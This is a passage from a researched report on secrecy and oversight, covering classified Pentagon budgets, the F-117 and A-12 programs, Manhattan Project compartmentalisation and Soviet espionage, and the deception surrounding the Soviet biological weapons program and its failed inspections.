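Classified weapons spending is harder to total because it is spread over many lines. In *How to Cut Half a Trillion Dollars from the Pentagon Budget Request*, Murphy, Williams and Burger (2026) give the best recent estimate, which is over $90 billion for classified procurement and research in the 2027 request, up from $61.5 billion in the 2025 request. They are campaigning for a smaller budget, but readers can check much of their figure. The "Classified Programs" line in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $58.7 billion for research alone, up from $35.3 billion actually budgeted for 2025. That leaves at least $31 billion for procurement. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists $413.1 billion for all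 procurement, and all research comes to $343.7 billion, so about 12 percent of the combined request is classified.

For comparison, the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon’s Black Budget Soars to Cold War Heights* reported a classified request of $30.1 billion for 2007, then the highest since 1988 after adjusting for inflation. The intelligence and weapons figures should not be added together, because the classified military lines include some intelligence money and outsiders cannot tell how much.

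### Two stealth aircraft

The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, is the usual example of a secret program that worked. Lockheed won the contract in November 1978 and flew the first aircraft 31 months later. A squadron was ready for combat in October 1983. In November 1988, the Air Force admitted that the aircraft existed. While the program was secret, a few cleared legislators knew about it and Congress kept funding it.

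By 1986, magazines were writing about a stealth fighter, and a toy company was selling a model of what it imagined the aircraft looked like. Ron Wyden, then a member of the House, complained that hobbyists could buy a model of something he was not allowed to see as a member of Congress. The model had the wrong shape, so the aircraft's design had stayed secret, but keeping its existence secret no longer protected much.

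The Navy's A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for carriers, was also a special access program. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it under a contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was broadly on track. Weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford. A Navy lawyer, Chester Paul Beach, investigated and found that the program's managers had cost data pointing to serious trouble but had reported more optimistic projections to their superiors. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had paid about $2.7 billion without receiving any aircraft.

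Cleared committees had also known about the A-12, but they were misinformed because the Secretary who briefed them was. In an ordinary program, more cost analysts, auditors and reporters would have examined the contract, and one of them might have raised the alarm earlier.

The companies argued that the government had withheld stealth knowledge from earlier programs that they had needed to do the work, but the courts could not try that defence without exposing state secrets. Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, the government could not recover the $1.35 billion it had demanded, and the companies could not collect on their own claims. They settled in 2014, when each company gave the Navy roughly $200 million in goods and services, without anyone having established in open court who was to blame.

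### Timber Wind and the reconnaissance office

Timber Wind was a nuclear-powered rocket that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence program, began developing secretly in 1987. Aftergood obtained documents about the program and made it public in April 1991, after it had spent about $139 million. One document gave a 1 in 2,325 chance that the reactor would hit New Zealand during a possible test flight over the far southern hemisphere. At Aftergood's request, the Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the program had deserved special access protection, and concluded in December 1992 that officials had not adequately justified that protection. By then the Air Force was running the project openly, and the government ended it soon afterwards.

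Section 119 requires a justification for each new program, but it does not require anyone outside the Pentagon to approve that justification. In this case, the independent review came five years late and happened because an outsider with leaked papers had requested it.

The National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs American spy satellites, and the government admitted its existence only in 1992. In August 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee revealed that the office was building a headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia, for more than $300 million, on a site that passed as a project of the contractor Rockwell. Senators said the office had never clearly told them the full cost. The office replied that papers it had sent to Congress included the money. It had scattered the costs among other items, as Groves had done to hide entire factories. A joint review by the Pentagon and the CIA found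 no intent to mislead, but it faulted the office for failing to follow the normal budget rules and present the building as a distinct project.

A year later reporters and auditors found that the office had built up far more money than it needed. Early reports put the surplus at over $1 billion, and by the spring of 1996 the estimate was close to $4 billion. Satellite programs had kept their own reserves, and the office's leaders had not tracked the total. The Pentagon and the CIA removed the director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy in February 1996, and the government redirected some of the money, including to the deployment of troops to Bosnia. Congress had approved this money year after year through cleared committees.

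### Are cleared committees enough?

Defenders of the system can point to the real powers of cleared members of Congress, who can read classified budgets, question officials and cut funding. Their secret instructions can also bind the agencies. Congress notes in the explanatory statement for its 2026 intelligence act that the classified schedule of amounts "has the status of law". The committees also catch problems, as when senators exposed the Chantilly building. Publishing the details of the F-117 in 1980 would have helped Soviet air defence engineers far more than it would have helped American voters.

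But the F-117 is weak evidence that the committees were good at checking secret programs. Its managers delivered a working aircraft quickly, so cleared members had no failure to detect. They missed the failure of the A-12, and the reconnaissance office's surplus grew for years under the same kind of supervision.

Overseers may be limited more by a lack of staff and expert advice than by a lack of access. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on the Bush administration's secret surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that without staff or counsel he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. That program was not a Pentagon special access program, but a chair who receives a waived report can be in much the same position. Outside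 the committees, the *Boston Globe* reported in 2006, most House members voted on intelligence bills without reading the classified parts, which they could see only in a secure room and could not discuss afterwards.

The claim that cleared committees provide enough oversight is most convincing for technical details. As with Chevaline, it is much less convincing for total cost, delays and the existence of large programs, which a wider group of auditors and legislators could check.

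Recent changes have been uneven. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*), imposed extensive reporting requirements on the Air Force's new F-47 fighter, an acknowledged program. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had classified its plan for spending $150 billion that Congress granted in a special budget law that July, according to *DOD's decision to classify budget reconciliation spending plan draws concerns* (Bertuca, 2025). Minority senators wrote to question the decision. Such inquiries usually carry the signatures of both parties' committee leaders, according to MyBaseGuide, a website for military families.

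In April 2026 the department's public budget tables itemized $121 billion of that money for planned research and procurement. Of the $65.5 billion for research, only $5.5 billion appeared under "Classified Programs".

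## How compartments keep insiders uninformed, and what this costs

Budget rules determine what legislators can learn about a secret program, and separate rules determine what its own staff can learn. The rules for staff matter to overseers because witnesses can report only what they know.

A worker normally has to pass two tests to see secret information. First, security officers investigate the worker's background and decide whether to grant a clearance. Then someone must decide that the worker has a "need to know", meaning that the job requires this particular information. The second test creates the compartments, so two people with the same clearance can work in adjacent rooms for years without either learning what the other does.

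Groves was more flexible about the first test than about the second. In June 1943 an Army investigator concluded that Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared the next month anyway, because he considered him essential. But according to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves allowed nobody access to information "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

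### Dividing up a factory

Manhattan Project employees worked in small teams that were forbidden to inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person's share revealed much about the whole. They told suppliers to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Security officers also assigned code names. Los Alamos became Site Y, plutonium became 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas.

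Sites generally needed a written agreement to exchange information. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer negotiated one between Los Alamos and Compton's laboratory in Chicago, which was working out how to make plutonium. The two laboratories could share only information that would help both, and nothing about production reactors, weapons or schedules. The agreement named the people who could take part and specified whether they should use reports, secret letters or visits. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

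Inside Los Alamos the rules were looser. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) recounts that Oppenheimer told Groves technical progress required letting scientists talk across specialties. Oppenheimer then set up regular meetings where the leaders of the research divisions shared their problems and results.

### What a plant worker knew

Most workers knew only about the work at their own site, and most did not know exactly what their plant made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product, saying it was only to help them do their jobs. This cover story may have discouraged questions better than silence would have. Security staff could not explain what the secret was, so they appealed to workers' patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front when asking them to keep it.

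Shapin reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,200 of the 120,000 people at work in early 1945. The guess is rough, but even if the true share was five times higher, 95 percent of the workers did not know.

### Leaks and spies

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* cites the project's official history, which reports that from September 1943 investigators looked into more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or other leaks, corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, and handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless, and the usual penalty was a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating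 energy in uranium 235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago, which they judged harmless.

These totals partly reflect how hard the agents looked, and they exclude leaks that nobody noticed. Officials who wrote part of the history in 1944 acknowledged that spies had tried to get in, but believed that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014) published that sentence in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* after the Energy Department released a page it had overlooked.

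The officials were badly wrong. Groves's security forces read mail and listened to telephone calls but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). At least four people there spied for the Soviet Union: Fuchs, Greenglass, the 19-year-old physicist Theodore Hall, and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whom historians identified only in 2019.

### Moscow learned before Congress

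Soviet intelligence probably first heard of atomic bomb work from Britain. *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, a National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview with the historian, describes how John Cairncross, secretary to the minister who supervised British atomic research, passed the minister's reports to Moscow. In late 1941 a communist doctor in New York added gossip from a physicist friend at Columbia University about an enormously powerful explosive. A few months later Moscow told its New York officers to make the uranium bomb a leading priority. Moscow gave that order about two years before Stimson briefed the first three members of Congress.

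By the time Engel took his rumours to the War Department in February 1945, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all agreed to give Moscow information from inside Los Alamos. At the Potsdam conference that July, Truman, who had himself known about the bomb for about three months, told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew.

Moscow had an advantage over Congress because it needed only a few well-placed people willing to break the law, and it employed officers to find them. Congress relied on the witnesses the War Department chose to send.

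### Did compartments limit the damage?

Defenders of compartments can reply that they are meant to limit what each spy can steal, since no organisation can exclude every spy. Los Alamos is a reasonable test, because the spies there had very different jobs. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) describes Seborer as a technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuit and saw only part of the project. Greenglass machined models of part of the bomb's trigger. Fuchs helped develop the implosion bomb, which used explosives to compress a plutonium core, and knew as much about it as anyone. His information was almost certainly the most useful of the four spies'. The losses therefore depended on access, as the defenders would expect. Even Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, which took place at other sites.

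But compartments did not protect the design from a man whose job was to work on it. Some less senior jobs also gave people access across compartments, because safety staff and designers usually need to see more of a plant than its operators do. George Koval, an American with a Moscow engineering degree, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio while spying for Soviet military intelligence. Russell McNutt, another Soviet source, worked for the company that designed Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant.

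Compartments also hindered the people hunting spies. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project, and Haynes says the bureau took a couple of years to discover it. In San Francisco, FBI and Army teams who were separately following the chemist Martin Kamen ran into each other at the door of the restaurant where he was meeting a Soviet officer. The project dismissed Kamen, who later testified that he and the officer had discussed only nuclear medicine.

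FBI agents following the Soviet officer Arthur Adams also saw him meeting Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory. Officials hesitated to arrest them, partly because arrests might publicise the project, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023). The Army called Hiskey up from the reserves and posted him to a remote station in Canada.

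Historians disagree about how much the stolen information helped the Soviet Union. Haynes argues that it showed Soviet engineers which methods worked, so they could skip the Americans' failures and build a bomb much faster and more cheaply. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the material and repeated the work. He adds that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and that Soviet scientists had to work out most of that themselves. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) says the first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. Compartments probably protected the production methods better than the design.

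Compartments also slowed the Americans, though nobody knows by how much. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, another physicist, told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if the relevant facts had not been in different compartments. But Groves believed compartments improved efficiency by "making our people stick to their knitting". Szilard and Groves each had a position to defend. James Franck, a physicist who disliked the policy, is more persuasive because he conceded the Army's main point. He said in September 1945 that the officers had needed to be unrelenting, but that the "stiff price" was wasted talent and lost time.

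### What secrecy cost the Soviet state

Soviet officials took the need-to-know principle further than Groves did and kept it up for decades. In the mid-1930s Andrei Zhdanov, the Communist Party chief in Leningrad, complained that officials responsible for secret production programs did not know what the programs were, while enemy sources learned of them "earlier than our party people". The economic historian Mark Harrison found the remark in the party archives and uses it in *Secrecy* to show how secrecy divided the Soviet state.

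Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, argues that secrecy protected the rulers but weakened the state they ruled. They could make decisions without pressure from interest groups, and nobody could judge their competence if the results were secret. In return, they had to accept slower administration, worse managers, abuses of office and ignorance at the top.

His best measurement concerns paperwork. Soviet offices tracked every secret document from its creation to its destruction or its place in an archive. The tracking system was itself secret, so its inventories and receipts were secret documents that needed tracking too. If each page of secret paper requires a fraction $r$ of a page to track it, then $P$ pages of ordinary business grow to

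$$P(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{P}{1-r}$$

pages, and tracking makes up a share $r$ of the total. Harrison classified 1,003 management files of the KGB, the Soviet security police, in Lithuania from 1954 to 1982. Accounting for secrets took up 34 percent of them, well ahead of police work at 20 percent. At that rate, 100 pages of business would become about 152. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, compares the burden to a turnover tax, which a government charges on every transaction.

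Harrison acknowledges that the 34 percent comes from one small branch of an unusually secretive organisation, and that the surviving files may not reflect how its officers spent their time. The figure may not be typical, but it is about ten times his estimate for the American government in 2010.

Fear of punishment caused further problems after Stalin introduced severe penalties in 1947 for revealing secrets through carelessness. The existence of each labour camp was a state secret, so a camp commandant could no longer legally tell a supplier, the railway or the bank who he was. Commandants wrote to their superiors to spread the blame, and the superiors set up working groups that debated for years without adopting a solution. Business continued because officials found ways around the law. The 1948 instructions for handling "secret" and "top secret" papers were top secret, so officials cleared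 only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had to obey.

The evidence on the selection of managers is weaker. In theory, a dictator fears subordinates who are able but secretly disloyal, and so screens able people more strictly than mediocre ones. Harrison examined 128 pieces of compromising evidence that the KGB held in 1972 on 79 people in senior posts in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys. Only three concerned the person's own recent behaviour. Most concerned family background or events at least twenty years old, which are poor guides to loyalty. But the files do not show that the people the KGB turned down were more able, and these 79 had kept their posts. Harrison and Zaksauskiene, in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, say only that the screening "may have" selected against talent, and argue that the Soviet economy was designed to limit such losses.

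Abuse of office is better documented and has more direct implications for oversight. In the 1930s civilian ministries labelled slush funds "secret" to keep auditors away. Weapons factories had to charge the army their costs plus a fixed margin, but they refused to disclose those costs to the army's purchasing agents, saying the costs were military secrets. In September 1937 the government entitled the defence ministry to annual cost figures, but the following March artillery officers complained that factories were still refusing to provide them. The Manhattan Project had a milder version of this problem. British officials found that the Americans used compartments as a convenient excuse to withhold information from them.

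The leaders also lacked information. By the 1980s only a handful of people were supposed to know the true defence budget, and in practice nobody did. In 1990 a senior colleague sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a misleading letter about the country's biological weapons program. The rulers accepted a less capable state because secrecy kept them in power, and the regime collapsed soon after Gorbachev relaxed that secrecy. Harrison therefore does not conclude that all of it was irrational.

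### Fewer people who could report a violation

Compartments that limit what workers could tell a spy usually also leave them knowing too little to help an auditor. Insiders can report a violation only if they recognise it, which is difficult if they have seen only a fragment of the program or heard a false account of it. A purchasing clerk who splits an order among several suppliers, for example, cannot tell whether the material is for a lawful purpose. The few people who understand the whole program are mostly its leaders and the people they trust.

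The constituents' complaints about the Manhattan Project fit this pattern. Workers at Oak Ridge could see waste or expensive housing, but hardly any could have said what the plants were for. The insiders who argued in the summer of 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without warning included Franck and Szilard, who worked at the Chicago laboratory and knew what the project was building.

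## Using civilian institutes as cover: the Soviet biological weapons program

Like the operators at Oak Ridge, most people who worked on Soviet biological weapons were told a false story about their work. But the Soviet program also had foreign overseers, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned it. To deceive them, Soviet leaders put much of the program inside institutes that officially did civilian research, and some of that research was real.

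### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. States may still hold dangerous microbes for medicine or defence, so whether a laboratory's work is legal depends largely on its purpose.

Britain proposed the treaty in 1969, and that November President Nixon ended the American offensive program. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments deleted the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors. Washington had already given up its own biological weapons, which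 it considered of little military use, and did not insist on inspections.

A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, and so had a special responsibility for upholding it.

### How biologists won the army's money

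At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program, which dated from 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

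Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up and realised that the armed forces would pay for it. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal. Several scientists who had worked in the program told Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a route to power and research money.

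Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and had to defend it against officers who saw no need for it alongside nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had only pretended to end their own program and had moved the work into companies and universities. This account is partly inference, because the Soviet documents are still classified. Even the claim that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum proposing the expansion comes from a man who heard about it from friends and never read it.

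American officials may have encouraged the Soviet suspicion. From about 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969, they undermined their own government's policy by using a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

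Leitenberg concludes that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision. He interviewed former officials and scientists and found no reference to the messages in Central Committee papers. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the lack of any reference is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. He and Zilinskas were less certain in their longer 2012 history. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they wrote that the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held.

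### Biopreparat and its legends

In 1973 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that was headed by a general, V. I. Ogarkov, and secretly reported to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, so new plants and laboratories of this kind did not look unusual. A 1974 decree ordered faster development of biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. The decree led to real civilian work, so officials had a truthful explanation for some of the hiring and construction that foreigners might notice.

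The leadership spread the program well beyond Biopreparat. The Ministry of Defence had its own institutes, the Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock, and institutes of the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences contributed research. Many of these institutes had an ordinary reason to keep dangerous microbes. One that studied foot-and-mouth disease, for instance, needed the virus. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing weapons if a major war seemed likely, so an inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons.

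Officials called a cover story a "legend", and each institute had more than one. Leitenberg's lecture slides, hosted by the University of Maryland (2019), describe three levels of knowledge. The example in the last row is Vector, a virus institute in Siberia.

| Level | What people heard about the institute | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Open legend | It did civilian research | Local residents and other outsiders |
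| Closed legend | It worked on defences against biological attack | Employees who needed an explanation for the secrecy |
| "F clearance" | It developed offensive weapons | About 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector |

About 15 percent of the work at Biopreparat institutes was civilian, partly to support the open legend. Employees who stopped believing that story could fall back on the closed legend, which explained the guards and the dangerous microbes as part of work that the treaty allowed.

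The KGB had two departments in every institute to control documents and communications. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and even in Politburo papers biological weapons were referred to as "special problems".

*Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles stating what it banned. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. Scientists at the military institutes knew of it, but were told that their job was to defend the motherland and that the Americans were breaking the treaty. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings with this message, and some had found the briefings crude.

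It is hard to know how many of the staff believed the cover stories. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Some scientists may have exaggerated their ignorance afterwards, because ignorance made them look less guilty.

### How large was it?

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Jonathan Tucker counts 47 non-military sites and five military ones in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999).

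Estimates of Biopreparat's staff vary. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) gives a figure of 25,000 employees in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, put the number at about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers, and estimated that the whole program employed about 70,000. These totals include technicians and many people who did not know they were working on weapons, so they do not show how many people knew the secret.

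Urban puts Biopreparat's budget at 100 million roubles a year, a figure that excludes the military institutes and seems incomplete even for Biopreparat. That is 4,000 roubles per employee if Biopreparat had 25,000 staff, or 2,500 if it had 40,000. The average Soviet wage in the mid-1980s was a little over 2,000 roubles a year, so either figure leaves little for buildings and equipment. The ministries may have paid for construction separately.

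### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. Workers had failed to replace a filter on a vent.

The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains the declassified American intelligence papers that followed. Analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The Soviet defence minister had also visited the city. Nobody had connected these signs until emigrants began to talk.

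Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This was a good cover story because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The state news agency answered American accusations in March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying". When American diplomats raised the matter privately, the Foreign Ministry accused them of harming the treaty.

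The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He doubted the agency's sources, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States at Meselson's invitation, and he called the meat story "completely plausible". The following year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

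Meselson was wrong, though he had some reason to be sceptical. The same intelligence agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge had not held up. But Soviet officials had chosen the data he saw and kept foreign investigators out of the city.

Meselson got into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his team returned in August 1993. Preserved tissue from the victims showed that they had inhaled the spores. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all were in a narrow band downwind of Compound 19. Meselson published the results in *Science* in November 1994, fifteen years after the deaths. He thought the leak was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the treaty permits. American analysts and Alibek disagreed, and Alibek said the compound had produced anthrax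 on an industrial scale.

Boris Yeltsin, who later became Russia's president, was the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. By his account, he complained to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who phoned the defence minister and told him to scrap the facility. Yeltsin believed this had happened, but the military had moved the work to another region.

### Pasechnik and the letter to Gorbachev

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence about the program, but their leaders took little interest in it. Christopher Davis, who worked on biological threats for British defence intelligence, blames "Nuclear Blindness", his term for the assumption that only nuclear weapons mattered. In *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014), he told Congress that almost everyone in Western defence and diplomacy had made this assumption.

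In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a business trip to Britain. He described a network of institutes that was modifying dangerous microbes for military use. He said nobody had told him directly why his institute existed, and that he had worked out its purpose from top secret documents. He learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty.

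Soviet officials knew what he could reveal and argued about what to admit. The journalist David Hoffman obtained some of their papers from the collection of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 that Moscow might exchange some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's past claims that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal. Central Committee staff complained that he should not even have circulated it to the fifteen people on his list.

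On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page letter about the program, which Gorbachev had requested. The letter admitted that the program existed but gave a selective and partly false history of it, and alleged that the Americans were doing the same. Zaikov misled Gorbachev even though, according to Leitenberg's slides, they were two of the only four people supposed to "know everything", along with Yazov and the head of the KGB.

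But Gorbachev was not innocent. The Politburo had discussed the program as early as November 1986, when it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the research. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal when he denied its existence to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher.

Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also lied. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft what Shevardnadze would tell the American secretary of state, James Baker. The resulting notes, translated in the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Alibek, then still at Biopreparat, had helped prepare the formal reply to the protest. He recalled that when he delivered it, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

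### Why London and Washington kept quiet

Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, five weeks after Pasechnik defected, and did not raise the biological weapons program. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times, always in private. They told Soviet officials that they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion.

Their main reason was that they needed Gorbachev. He was negotiating over German reunification and large cuts in Soviet forces while his position weakened. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, described him in May 1990 as "less a man in control than an embattled leader" (National Security Archive, 2020). A public accusation might have strengthened the generals who opposed him. After 1991, Yeltsin was spared a public accusation for the same reason.

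This was a defensible choice, since the other negotiations removed tens of thousands of Soviet weapons, but it also meant that Western governments helped keep the secret. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until Urban interviewed him in January 1993, more than three years after his defection. In the meantime, quiet diplomacy was mostly not working, but the legislatures and publics of the countries under threat could not judge this or press Moscow.

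### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat. The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in all the visits and wrote the fullest public account of them, *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). He explains that the two sides spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the boundaries of the sites and the size of the team. The delay gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse their cover stories.

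The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of some laboratories. At Vector, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said test chambers were for agricultural projects. The team found no weapon but left more suspicious than when it arrived, because the explanations were inconsistent with the facilities.

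Moscow had meanwhile demanded visits in return. A Soviet team that included Alibek toured four American sites in December 1991 and saw the remains of the program Nixon had ended. At Pine Bluff, Arkansas, the remains included derelict filling lines and storage bunkers. The Soviet side claimed that the United States had kept a weapons capability in reserve.

### Yeltsin admits it

Yeltsin told Bush privately in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. On 11 April he issued a decree ending the program. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists an *Izvestiya* article from later that month headlined "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". In an interview in May, Yeltsin said that his own experts had tried to stop him from learning the truth.

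Yeltsin had not gained control of the officials who had run the program. They advised him to continue it, and he promised London and Washington that he would dismiss them but never did. In August 1992, after hearing from another defector, the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of the program were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, told Urban that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?"

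Alibek defected to the United States that autumn. He had helped host the 1991 visits, and he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors.

### How the inspections collapsed

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three governments were also supposed to arrange access to military sites.

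Russia carried out the first inquiry under the agreement in November 1992, at Pasechnik's old institute. The British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators then concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong.

British and American teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, including a return to Obolensk. Before each visit, the two sides had to agree on what counted as a site. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and Russia used the legal boundary between them to keep inspectors out of the neighbouring buildings. It offered to open those buildings only if the visitors gave up other sites on their list. At three of the four places, the teams still found evidence of banned activity since 1975, such as hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

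Reciprocity did more damage than these restrictions. Davis says American diplomats accepted it at their first meeting with Soviet negotiators in London in 1990. Both sides had to accept inspections, though only one was suspected of cheating. Russian inspectors visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer in 1994, and Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally before the company would admit them. Russia also asked for access to American military laboratories abroad, and could point to any refusal as a sign that the Americans were hiding something.

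Talks about the rules for visiting military sites continued until 1995 and produced nothing. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who never replied. The Russian military had blocked the process, but by then neither the American nor the British government was willing to use much political influence to save it.

Pfizer's experience also influenced negotiations over a protocol to add inspections to the treaty, which its members had been working on since 1995. American drug companies opposed the protocol, and Kelly considers their anger over the visits one reason the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. That December, less than two hours before a conference was due to close, American diplomats proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). The treaty still has no formal verification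 system.

### Why the military sites stayed closed

Western governments eventually learned much about the civilian institutes by paying for access. After 1991 many of these institutes could not pay their scientists, and foreign grants for peaceful research brought American colleagues into laboratories that had been secret a few years earlier. Leitenberg believes that the former Biopreparat and agricultural sites that received such aid are doing legitimate work.

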